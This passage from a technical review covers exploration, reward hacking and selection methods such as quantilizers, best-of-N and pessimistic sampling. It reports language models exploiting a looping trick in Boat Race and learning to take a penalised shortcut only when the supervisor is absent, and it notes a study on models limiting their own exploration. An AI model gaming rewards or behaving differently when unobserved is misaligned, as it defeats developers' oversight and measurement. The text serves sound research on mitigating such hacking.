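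*Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) compared several methods on harder mazes, with 100 runs each. In the most deceptive maze, neither objective-based search nor a random baseline ever found the goal. Novelty search found it 48 times. Surprise search, which favours behaviour that differs from what one would expect based on earlier generations, found it 67 times. Unlike the random baseline, the successful methods kept track of what the search had already tried.

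A robot's final position has only two coordinates, so a search can cover most of the possibilities. Programs can differ in far more ways, most of them irrelevant, so a novelty search for a compiler could spend its whole budget on useless variety. Lehman and Stanley themselves say that the method is no panacea. Novelty search also needs a separate test to recognise a solution. If that test has a flaw, the search can stop at an exploit, since an exploit may be just as novel as a genuine solution.

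Quality-diversity methods use both novelty and the score. The best known, MAP-Elites, divides the possible behaviours into niches and keeps the highest-scoring candidate in each (Mouret, 2018, *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation*). If programs that store answers and programs that compute them fell into different niches, MAP-Elites would keep the half-finished program from the coding example, and the agent could go on improving it. However, an exploit that works for any program, such as rewriting the test file, could fill every niche. MAP-Elites also needs many evaluations. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015), which introduced the method, described the evidence for its performance as promising but preliminary.

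### Language models in the gridworlds

A 2026 study attributes reward hacking in language models to a similar failure to explore. It uses small grid-based games from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017), which were designed to test reinforcement-learning agents. Each game has an observed reward, which the agent receives, and a hidden reward, which measures what the designers wanted. In some games the two differ, so the observed reward is a flawed proxy.

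In Boat Race, the agent should travel clockwise round a square track of eight cells. It loses 1 point for each step and earns 3 for entering any of the four arrow tiles in the right direction. The hidden reward adds a point for each clockwise move and deducts one for each anticlockwise move. An agent can exploit the observed reward by repeatedly stepping onto an arrow tile and back.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the games into text and gave language models 50 steps per episode. The prompt showed the grid and the possible moves but didn't explain the goal or the rewards. In one episode, GPT-5-mini fell into the two-cell loop after step 36 and carried on even though it wrote in its reasoning that it was going back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking drove proper laps and averaged a hidden reward of 48 out of a possible 50.

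They then used GRPO to train four Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. In Boat Race, models of all four sizes learned the loop. In another game, Absent Supervisor, a shortcut to the goal crosses a penalty tile. The observed reward deducts the penalty only when a supervisor is present, which is half the time, but the hidden reward always deducts it. The table gives approximate results after training for the two largest models.

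| Game and model | Observed, before | Hidden, before | Observed, after | Hidden, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat Race, 7B | −24 | −23 | 22 | 0 |
| Boat Race, 14B | −35 | −29 | 22 | 0 |
| Absent Supervisor, 7B (two of three runs) | −50 | −56 | 25 | 10 |
| Absent Supervisor, 14B | −62.5 | −62.5 | 40 | 25 |

The gap between the two rewards widened in every row, but the hidden reward also rose, so this isn't overoptimisation, at least not by the end of these runs. The models improved on a very poor start but stopped well short of what the designers wanted. The 14B runs ended before training had fully converged.

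Çağatan and Zhao's explanation is that the models settle on a strategy too early. A language model can already read the grid and head for the nearest reward, so it finds a rewarding trick almost immediately. GRPO reinforces the trick, and the model never tries the safer behaviour. In Boat Race, a policy that moved at random would have a 1 in 65,536 chance of making the eight correct moves in a row needed to complete a lap. It would enter an arrow tile correctly far more often. Judging by their scores, the untrained models did so about five to nine times per episode.

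Encouraging exploration should help if lock-in is the cause, but none of the attempts did. In Absent Supervisor, a prompt that asked the model to consider unexplored areas and question the obvious move delayed the exploit without preventing it. Showing the model its last ten steps instead of two made no difference. An entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading probability over more possible next words, had no useful effect at a weight of 0.01 and made the output incoherent at 0.1.

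### Whether lock-in explains the results

Çağatan and Zhao conclude that entropy bonuses are the wrong tool, because they vary individual words when the model needs to commit to a different route. This is plausible, since a model can phrase its reasoning in many ways and still move left every time.

*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) gives some reason to think that a better exploration tool could work. Its bonus favours responses whose internal representations in the model are unlike those of other responses. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a 7B model trained with this bonus needed 80 attempts per problem to match what the same model achieved in 256 attempts after ordinary GRPO. But a program could check the answers to these problems, so the result shows that the bonus helps the model find correct answers but doesn't show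 whether it prevents reward hacking.

The equal rewards for laps and the two-cell loop are a bigger problem for the lock-in explanation. A lap of Boat Race takes eight steps and enters four arrow tiles, so it earns 4 × 3 − 8 = 4 points. The two-cell loop earns 3 − 2 = 1 point every two steps. Both average half a point per step, or 25 points over 50 steps. Çağatan and Zhao call laps the globally optimal policy, but the observed reward doesn't favour them over the loop. If the models had discovered laps, GRPO would probably have reinforced whichever behaviour was already more common.

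In Absent Supervisor, the shortcut earns more than the intended behaviour when nobody is watching, because it takes fewer steps and carries no penalty. The exploration prompt made the model explore more at first, but the model still settled on the shortcut, as one would expect from the rewards.

The 14B model's scores suggest that it had even found the safe route. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, and the published scores imply a penalty of 30. A model that always took the shortcut would incur the penalty in half the episodes, so its observed reward could average at most 35. The 14B model reached about 40, so it must have taken the safe route in at least a third of the supervised episodes. Its gap of about 15 points is what a model would get by taking the shortcut nearly every time the supervisor was absent, so it seems to have learned to choose its route based on whether the supervisor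 was there.

The exploit also does not depend on a language model's initial competence. According to *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026), a network with fewer than 16,000 parameters finds the Boat Race exploit by itself when it trains on the observed reward. Leike and colleagues expected their own agents to fail at such games because the agents had no way to handle a reward that left out part of what the designers intended.

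The best example of lock-in comes from a third game, Island Navigation. The smaller models walked into the water, apparently mistaking it for the goal. This ended the episode quickly and so lost less reward than wandering, which was enough for GRPO to reinforce it. Reaching the goal would have earned far more, and one 14B run learned to do so. The failure of entropy bonuses here is therefore evidence against the bonuses rather than against the diagnosis of lock-in. But because the observed and hidden rewards are the same in this game, this was a failure to learn the task rather than reward hacking.

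### Penalising a trivial answer

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, trained a 4-billion-parameter model to rewrite users' queries so that a search system would find more relevant documents. The reward, between 0 and 1, depended on how highly the system ranked the relevant documents in its top ten results. When they reproduced earlier methods, the model tended to learn to copy the original query, even though better rewrites earned a higher reward.

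On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, the original queries scored 0.663. The untrained model's rewrites averaged 0.637, so a typical rewrite did worse than copying the original query. The researchers suggest that the search system had trained on these benchmarks and was sensitive to small changes in wording. GPT-4.1's rewrites averaged 0.712, so good rewrites could still beat copying. Copying was therefore a local optimum, which the researchers call deceptive.

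They made two changes to stop the model from copying queries. An earlier prompt had told the model to leave a query unchanged if it couldn't find a better one, so they replaced that prompt with one that encouraged different kinds of rewriting. They also reduced the reward slightly whenever the model copied the query exactly.

| Training condition | Score on HotpotQA | Queries changed |
|---|---|---|
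| Prompt that allows copying | 0.671 | 50.9% |
| Prompt that encourages rewriting | 0.694 | 95.1% |
| Prompt that encourages rewriting, with a penalty of 0.02 | 0.692 | 99.8% |

The new prompt accounts for all the improvement. The penalty nearly eliminated copying but didn't raise the score, perhaps because some original queries were already as good as they could be. This gives little support to *SAGE*'s claim that an explicit penalty is necessary. The researchers didn't test the penalty with the old prompt, where there would have been more copying to discourage. Since the old prompt had recommended copying, part of the gain may come from removing a bad instruction rather than from exploration.

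It's also debatable whether copying a query is reward hacking. The copied query does find the documents that its score reflects, so the score isn't misleading. The model has produced an adequate query when a better one was available.

### Bonuses that can be hacked

A bonus for exploring is itself a proxy, because the designer wants useful new ideas and can only measure some kind of difference. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning*, added such a bonus to GRPO for mathematics problems. One version measured how little a response's wording overlapped with that of the other responses in its group. Another measured what share of its formulas appeared in none of the others. The total reward was

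$$r'_i=r_i+\lambda\,r_i^{\text{int}},$$

where $r_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, $r_i^{\text{int}}$ is the diversity bonus, and $\lambda$ is its weight.

On a hard problem, writing something unusual is much easier than getting the answer right. Hu and colleagues therefore capped the bonus for unusual responses at a fixed limit, reduced its weight as training went on, and gave it only when the response was correct.

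To test the last of these conditions, they tried giving the bonus to all responses or only to wrong ones. In both cases, the responses became extremely long, because longer responses could more easily be different, and accuracy on the test problems fell sharply. A length penalty stopped the growth, but accuracy remained poor. When only correct responses received the bonus, the best version averaged 43.1% on six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 40.7% for a GRPO variant without the bonus.

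Clipping alone would not have been enough, because GRPO rescales rewards within each group. Suppose all eight responses to a problem are wrong. If seven get a bonus of 0.02 and the last gets 0.03, the last has the same advantage as if it were the only correct answer in the group. The model learns to be different on the problems it can't solve. Requiring a correct answer for the bonus removes this effect.

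Hu and colleagues also offer a proof that their bonus doesn't change which policy is best. They define the bonus as a sum of changes in diversity from one word to the next, and nearly all the terms cancel, leaving a multiple of the finished response's diversity. The usual guarantee for this kind of bonus requires the remainder to be the same for every response, but here it differs between responses. With a large enough weight on the bonus and no further conditions, an unusual wrong answer could outscore an ordinary correct one.

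The correctness condition is only as reliable as the check that enforces it. If a judge accepts worthless strings, a bonus for varied "correct" responses will encourage the policy to find more kinds of worthless string.

### A test for telling the two cases apart

Whether more exploration will help depends on whether the intended behaviour or the exploit is rarer under the base policy, and on which of them earns more proxy reward. A developer can often measure both before training.

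| | Intended behaviour scores higher | Exploit scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Intended behaviour is rarer | More exploration can end the hacking, as with copied queries | The policy hacks early, and more exploration won't stop it |
| Exploit is rarer | The policy is likely to learn the task, and more exploration does little harm | More exploration raises the risk |

If the intended behaviour and the hack score the same, as laps and the loop do in Boat Race, the agent will probably settle on whichever is more common. Exploration could change which one that is, but their scores would still be equal. It would be better to change the rewards so that laps earn more than the loop.

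To compare the scores, the developer can write one good solution and one exploit by hand and run the scorer on both. For Boat Race, this takes a few lines of arithmetic. To estimate how common each behaviour is, the developer has to sample from the base policy, which works badly for rare behaviours. If an exploit doesn't appear in 1,000 samples, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%. At that rate, ten training steps of 256 responses each would produce several exploits.

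Even when the intended behaviour has the highest score, the policy may not reach it if every step towards it lowers the score. Tuyls and colleagues point out that GRPO makes no progress when the base policy almost never earns a reward. In that case, the developer may have to supply worked examples or easier versions of the task instead of waiting for the policy to find a solution by chance.

In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) raise the further possibility that a model might limit its own exploration during training. If it did, the frequency of a behaviour in its samples would be a poor guide to whether the model is capable of it.

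## Searching widely but selecting less hard

Finding a rare good answer requires examining many candidates. In best-of-n, a larger pool also means harder selection, because the method always returns the candidate with the highest proxy score. Several proposals control pool size and selection strength separately, so that a search can examine many candidates without relying entirely on the proxy to choose among them.

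### Choosing at random from the top fraction

Jessica Taylor made the best-known proposal in a 2016 paper. Her quantilizer ranks the base policy's behaviours by proxy reward, keeps the top fraction $q$, and draws one of those at random in proportion to its original probability. With $q=1$ it follows the base policy, and as $q$ shrinks it approaches an agent that always picks the highest-scoring behaviour. *New paper* (2015), an announcement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Taylor worked, suggests a base policy built from what a human would be likely to do. A plan that almost no human would consider then stays improbable, even if its proxy reward is very high.

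Discarding everything outside the top fraction multiplies the probability of whatever remains by $1/q$. A quantilizer $Q$ therefore never makes a behaviour $y$ more than $1/q$ times as likely as it was under the base policy $P$. Now let $c(y)$ be any harm that the proxy overlooks, as long as it is never negative. Its average under the quantilizer is

$$\sum_y Q(y)\,c(y)\;\le\;\sum_y \frac{P(y)}{q}\,c(y)=\frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P}[c(y)].$$

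A quantilizer's average harm is at most $1/q$ times the base policy's, even if nobody knows what the harm is or where the proxy goes wrong. For example, if an exploit has the highest proxy reward and the base policy chooses it with a probability of one in a million, an agent that maximises the proxy will always choose it, while a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ will choose it about once in 10,000 decisions.

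In practice, a developer would draw $N$ responses and pick one at random from the $k$ with the highest scores. If each response has probability $p$ of being a particular exploit, the $N$ responses contain $Np$ copies of it on average. Each copy is returned with probability at most $1/k$, so the chance of returning the exploit is at most $Np/k$. Best-of-n is the case $k=1$, so the same bound holds with $n$ in place of $1/q$. The table shows the results for the one-in-a-million exploit.

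| Candidates examined | Picks at random from | Chance of returning the exploit |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | the top scorer only | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | the top 100 | 0.01% |
| 1,000,000 | the top 10,000 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 | the top scorer only | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | the top scorer only | 63% |

The widest of the first three searches samples 10,000 times as many candidates as the narrowest, but all three are equally likely to return the exploit. They also perform almost equally well, returning a response that averages the 99.0th percentile of the base policy's scores with 100 candidates and about the 99.5th with a million. Most of the benefit of a wide search comes from selecting harder as the pool grows, which a quantilizer does not do.

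The same limit applies to good behaviours. If one response in a million is a correct proof of an open problem, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ returns it on average at most once in 10,000 attempts, even if the proxy ranks it first. Evolutionary searches for new mathematical constructions would lose most of their value under this limit.

The agent chooses at random because a fixed choice can turn a one-in-a-million behaviour into a certainty, which breaks the bound. This is why it shouldn't always take the option at the 95th percentile, as a reader of the forum post *explained simply quantilizers* asked about. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, makes the same objection to agents that maximise a weighted sum of proxy reward and similarity to human behaviour, because they can also settle on one very rare action.

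Taylor also proved that a quantilizer gets the most proxy reward of any policy that never multiplies a behaviour's probability by more than $1/q$. It does this by raising the highest-scoring behaviours to that limit until the probabilities add up to 1. No weaker limit gives the same guarantee if a developer knows only the average hidden harm under the base policy, because all of the harm might fall on the behaviour the optimiser has favoured most.

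### Where the bound gives little protection

A quantilizer can't make a bad base policy safe. If a base policy hacked 1.2% of the time, the rate among o4-mini's puzzle solutions, and its hacks scored higher than its other outputs, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ would return only hacks.

Wahi's model with five possible answers shows both outcomes. Proxy A overrates two rare answers, which make up 4% of the base policy's output. Under this proxy, a quantilizer with $q=0.2$ gets an average true reward of 0.79, compared with 0.65 for best-of-5, which has the same fivefold limit. Lowering $q$ to 0.04 leaves only the two overrated answers, and the true reward drops to 0.36. Proxy B overrates a worthless answer that makes up half of the base policy's output, so the quantilizer with $q=0.2$ always returns that answer and gets a true reward of zero.

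Repeated use also weakens the protection. At one exploit per 10,000 decisions, a system that makes 10,000 independent decisions has a 63% chance of at least one. The protection is weaker still for long plans if the agent quantilizes each step separately. Suppose an exploit takes three steps, each with a probability of one in 1,000 under the base policy, so the whole sequence has a probability of one in a billion. With $q=0.01$, each step can become 100 times as likely, and the sequence a million times as likely. Ranking whole plans instead would restore the hundredfold limit, but the agent would need to score complete plans before acting.

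The condition that the harm is never negative also matters. Suppose a base policy does something disastrous 1% of the time and something wonderful another 1% of the time, and the proxy doesn't capture the harm or the benefit. If the two cancel out, the average hidden harm is zero. But if the disasters have the highest proxy reward, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ produces only disasters. Carey proves that quantilizers have the best guarantee only when there is a limit to how much the proxy can underrate behaviours. If it can both underrate and overrate them without limit, following the base policy is the only strategy with any guarantee.

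Carey tested the idea on three simulated tasks, training quantilizers to imitate the highest-scoring fraction of human demonstrations. In one task, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, while the true reward depended on how far and how long it hopped. A conventional reinforcement-learning agent leaned forward and fell over. The quantilizers earned a higher true reward than the reinforcement-learning agents on all three tasks. The strictest quantilizer also clearly beat simple imitation of all the demonstrations at hopping, but the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the other two tasks, including a pinball game, the only task where the theory gave a guarantee.

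### Coverage

How much a search can gain depends on how often the base policy produces the behaviours one wants, which is its coverage. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, measure it for a base policy $P$ and a better target policy $\pi^*$ with the coefficient

$$C=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi^*}\left[\frac{\pi^*(y)}{P(y)}\right].$$

A high coefficient means poor coverage. If 2% of the base policy's answers are correct, and the target policy gives only correct answers, in the same relative proportions as the base policy, then each correct answer becomes 50 times as likely. $C$ is therefore 50.

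Coverage matters because developers can normally check a proxy only on ordinary responses. Let $\varepsilon$ be the proxy's typical error on the base policy's responses (the square root of the average squared error), and suppose it is 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. If all of the error falls on the 2% of answers that are correct, the typical error on those answers is $\sqrt{50}\times 0.02$, or about 0.14. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method and any number of samples, there is some problem on which the method falls short of the target policy by at least $\tfrac14\sqrt{C}\,\varepsilon$, a limit that only better coverage or a better proxy can lower.

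Best-of-N may find no good answer if it draws too few samples, but if it draws too many, the winner may be an answer that the proxy ranks wrongly. The quantilizer argument limits the second risk. Because squared error is never negative, best-of-N can raise its average at most $N$-fold, so the typical error on the returned answer is at most $\sqrt{N}\,\varepsilon$. In the example, 200 samples include no correct answer only 2% of the time, and the limit on the error is 0.28. With 2,500 samples the limit is 1, which is the whole scale, so it gives no protection. Huang and colleagues show that on some problems the loss does grow about as fast as $\sqrt{N}$, so this growth isn't just a weakness of the proof.

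Best-of-N with a well-chosen $N$ is still close to optimal if no single response has to become much more likely than it is under the base policy. A task with only right and wrong answers meets this condition if the base policy is right reasonably often. The condition can fail even when the coefficient $C$ is low. Suppose the target policy gives one answer 99.9% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, while the base policy gives them with probabilities of 10% and one in a million. The ratio of target to base probability averages only 11, but it is 1,000 for the second answer. Huang and colleagues prove that on problems of this kind, best-of-N can fall short of the optimum at every $N$. Making the proxy 1,000 times as accurate might then reduce the loss only about 100-fold.

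### Pessimistic sampling

Huang and colleagues propose a method called InferenceTimePessimism, which has one setting for the number of candidates and another for how hard to select. The selection setting is a positive number $\eta$, and larger values make the choice more cautious. When scores range from 0 to 1, the method works as follows:

1. Draw $N$ responses from the base policy and score them with the proxy.
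2. Find the threshold $\tau$ at which the average of $\max(0,\,s-\tau)$ over the scores $s$ equals $\eta$.
3. Draw fresh responses one at a time. Reject any that score below $\tau$, and accept a response with score $s$ above it with probability $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$.
4. Return the first response accepted. If none of $N$ responses passes, return one more draw from the base policy.

Suppose a model has five equally likely answers with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1. With $\eta=0.1$ the threshold is 0.65, so the method always accepts the top answer and accepts the second-best 43% of the time. The table gives the resulting chance of returning each answer.

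| Setting | Score 0.2 | Score 0.4 | Score 0.6 | Score 0.8 | Score 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| η = 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| η = 0.1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 30% | 70% |
| η = 0.5 | 4% | 12% | 20% | 28% | 36% |

Once the pool is large enough to estimate the threshold well, no response becomes more than about $1+1/\eta$ times as likely as under the base policy. With $\eta=0.1$, the limit is a factor of 11, whether the method examines a thousand candidates or a million. The probability of the one-in-a-million exploit therefore rises to at most about 11 in a million.

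The method matches the theoretical limit, up to a constant factor, if $\eta$ is set to $\varepsilon/\sqrt{C}$, but a developer rarely knows $\varepsilon$ or $C$. The guarantee also assumes that rewards have a maximum and that $\varepsilon$ describes the proxy's error on the particular prompt, which may be larger than its average error over many prompts. For a fixed $\eta$, the guaranteed performance doesn't get worse as $N$ grows, though actual performance can still fall if it starts above the guaranteed level.

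Huang and colleagues compared the method with best-of-N on mathematics and science questions, using several language models and four reward models. For each question, they generated 20,000 responses and repeatedly drew smaller pools from them. The table shows the change in accuracy relative to the base policy when Phi-3-Mini, a small Microsoft model, answered GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

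| Reward model | Parameters | Best-of-8,192 | InferenceTimePessimism |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST | 1.4 billion | −5.6% | +0.9% |
| Gemma-RM | 2 billion | +4.1% | +5.6% |
| Llama-RM | 3 billion | +12.1% | +12.0% |
| Armo-RM | 7 billion | +13.1% | +12.4% |

Pessimism prevented the damage from the weakest reward model, but its 0.9% gain over the base policy in that case was within the margin of error. With the two largest reward models, pessimism made no clear difference. Changing the reward model mattered much more than changing the selection method.

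The comparison also favours pessimism, because the researchers used the best value of $\eta$ for each case but fixed best-of-N at 8,192 samples. A smaller $N$ might have closed some of the gap. Many of the differences across the full set of tests weren't statistically significant. Huang and colleagues suspect this is because the answers were either right or wrong, and expect pessimism to have a larger advantage on tasks such as grading whole proofs.

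### Tuning how hard to select

Khalaf and colleagues study a simpler method, soft best-of-n. It draws $n$ candidates and picks one with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda s}$, where $s$ is the candidate's score. A larger $\lambda$ makes the selection stricter. The same method produced the modest and uncertain gains for the robots with a faulty simulator. If scores lie between 0 and 1, no response becomes more than $e^\lambda$ times as likely as in a single draw, however large the pool. With $\lambda=3$, that limit is about 20.

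They also introduce best-of-Poisson, which draws a random number from a Poisson distribution with average $\mu$, adds one, and runs best-of-n with that many samples. The resulting distribution of responses is almost identical to the one that earns the most proxy reward for its KL divergence. When scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than the optimal distribution's. The method's only setting, $\mu$, can take any positive value, whereas $n$ must be a whole number.

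However, Best-of-Poisson doesn't separate breadth from selection strength. It always returns the top scorer, so raising $\mu$ increases both, and a response can become up to $\mu+1$ times as likely as it would be without selection. The method's efficiency at raising proxy reward doesn't help if the proxy is wrong.

Khalaf and colleagues' HedgeTune procedure searches for the hacking threshold, the setting beyond which the true reward starts to fall. It takes a set of responses with both proxy and true scores, converts each proxy score to a percentile, and calculates the setting at which a small change would leave the average true reward unchanged. For soft best-of-n, this is the $\lambda$ at which the true reward and the proxy percentile have zero covariance among the responses that the method returns. Below that point, higher-scoring responses still tend to be better, so selecting harder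 helps. Since the true reward can change direction more than once, a developer should check the whole curve instead of relying on the first point found.

The procedure needs true rewards only once, for calibration, and Khalaf and colleagues suggest getting them from an LLM judge or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. If that scorer makes the same errors as the proxy, the tuning won't detect them. The labels must also cover the top of the proxy's ranking. Most best-of-1,000 winners come from the top 0.1% of responses, so a developer who checks whether best-of-1,000 is safe by labeling 1,000 random responses will have, on average, only one from that group.

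In one test, the researchers generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and reversed the relation between proxy and true reward for the top-scoring 5%. Tuned soft best-of-n achieved about 10% more true reward than ordinary best-of-n once $n$ reached about 50. In a more realistic test, they trained small reward models to imitate a larger one, which served as the true reward. Tuning $\lambda$ kept the true reward near its peak and prevented it from falling as $n$ grew. Some of the small models were misleading from the start, and for those the best setting was $\lambda=0$, which ignores the proxy.

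### Penalising unfamiliar answers

Another approach still chooses the top scorer, but first lowers the scores of candidates on which the proxy is likely to be unreliable. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, do this by reversing a technique for exploration. That technique trains a network to predict some feature of what the agent sees and rewards the agent when the prediction fails, because a large error suggests that the agent has found something new. Their method, caution, instead lowers a candidate's score for the same kind of error.

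The reward model's early layers turn each response into a list of numbers. Yu and colleagues train a small second network to predict those numbers, using the language model's ordinary responses to training questions. It learns to predict them well for typical responses but tends to do badly on strange ones. To choose among candidates, the method subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from each candidate's score and returns the candidate with the highest result. This requires no human labels, and checking a candidate takes about as much compute as scoring it.

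Block also worked on InferenceTimePessimism, which the newer paper calls too conservative because it treats all unusual responses alike. Yu and colleagues tested caution with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the OASST reward model, the weakest scorer in the earlier experiments. They trained the predictor only on GSM8K, then tested it on GSM8K, harder mathematics problems (MATH-500), and a mixed set of reasoning tasks (BigBench-Hard). Each pair of figures in the table gives the best accuracy at any number of samples, followed by the accuracy with 512 samples.

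| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 | BigBench-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 79.3%, 71.5% | 11.5%, 8.5% | 17.3%, 1.7% |
| Reward model with penalty | 82.6%, 81.1% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 18.5%, 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3%, 80.3% | 13.6%, 11.9% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

On GSM8K, the penalty prevented most of the decline. The paper describes accuracy there as improving consistently with more samples, but its figures show a drop of 1.5 percentage points from the peak.

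On the other two sets, the best method ignored the reward model and picked the most familiar-looking response, so familiarity was a better guide to correctness there than this reward model's score. Using the score evidently made selection worse on those questions, so the results don't show that caution can extract useful information from it there. Familiarity may not be the better guide on tasks where the best answers are unusual, and caution would penalise those answers too.

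The choice of prediction target also matters. When the second network predicted the output of a random network, as in the original exploration technique, accuracy on GSM8K with 512 samples never exceeded 74.9%. When it predicted the reward model's own features, accuracy reached 81.0%.

Caution changes the score but doesn't limit how hard the method selects. An exploit that looks familiar gets no penalty, so a search over a large enough pool will still find it. If the base policy often produces the exploit, the predictor will have learned to treat it as normal. Yu and colleagues also prove that caution beats best-of-N as the pool grows, but their proof covers only a simplified setting with linear rewards, and their main experiments stop at 512 samples.

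### KL penalties, early stopping and multiple scorers

None of these methods makes an exploit impossible, the way removing an agent's permission to edit its tests would. Neither does the KL penalty, the usual safeguard in reinforcement learning. The penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, which limits how much selection can accumulate over a training run and also affects which candidates later steps examine. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, however, it was no better for the true reward than stopping training earlier.

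KL divergence is an average over responses, so it doesn't limit how much more likely any one response can become. If the base policy returns an exploit one time in a million, a quantilizer with $q=0.01$ returns it at most 0.01% of the time. The quantilizer's KL divergence from the base policy is 4.6 nats, and another policy with the same divergence could return the exploit 38% of the time.

Huang and colleagues point to a related problem with the policy that best balances proxy reward against a KL penalty. This policy multiplies each response's original probability by an amount that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose nearly every response scores 0 and the exploit scores 1. If the policy returns the exploit 2% of the time with a penalty weight of 0.1, halving the weight raises that to more than 99%. With the same two weights, InferenceTimePessimism would make the exploit only 11 and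 21 times as likely as it was originally, because its penalty, based on the chi-squared divergence, rises much faster than KL when a rare response becomes common.

Early stopping limits both the number of candidates examined and the number of rounds of selection. Deciding when to stop requires an independent measure of quality, since the proxy reward may keep rising throughout. Stopping early also prevents any useful learning that would have come later, which is a serious loss if the policy has only just begun to find good solutions.

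Using several scorers improves the proxy without narrowing the search. A developer might train three reward models and rank each response by its lowest score. If each model overrates 5% of bad responses and their errors are independent, all three overrate only about one in 8,000 bad responses. If they learned the same mistake from similar data, all three could overrate the same 5%. Khalaf and colleagues describe the results of such ensembles as mixed. Taking the lowest score also rejects good responses that any one model underrates. If each model independently underrates 10% of good responses, 27% get a low score from at least one model.
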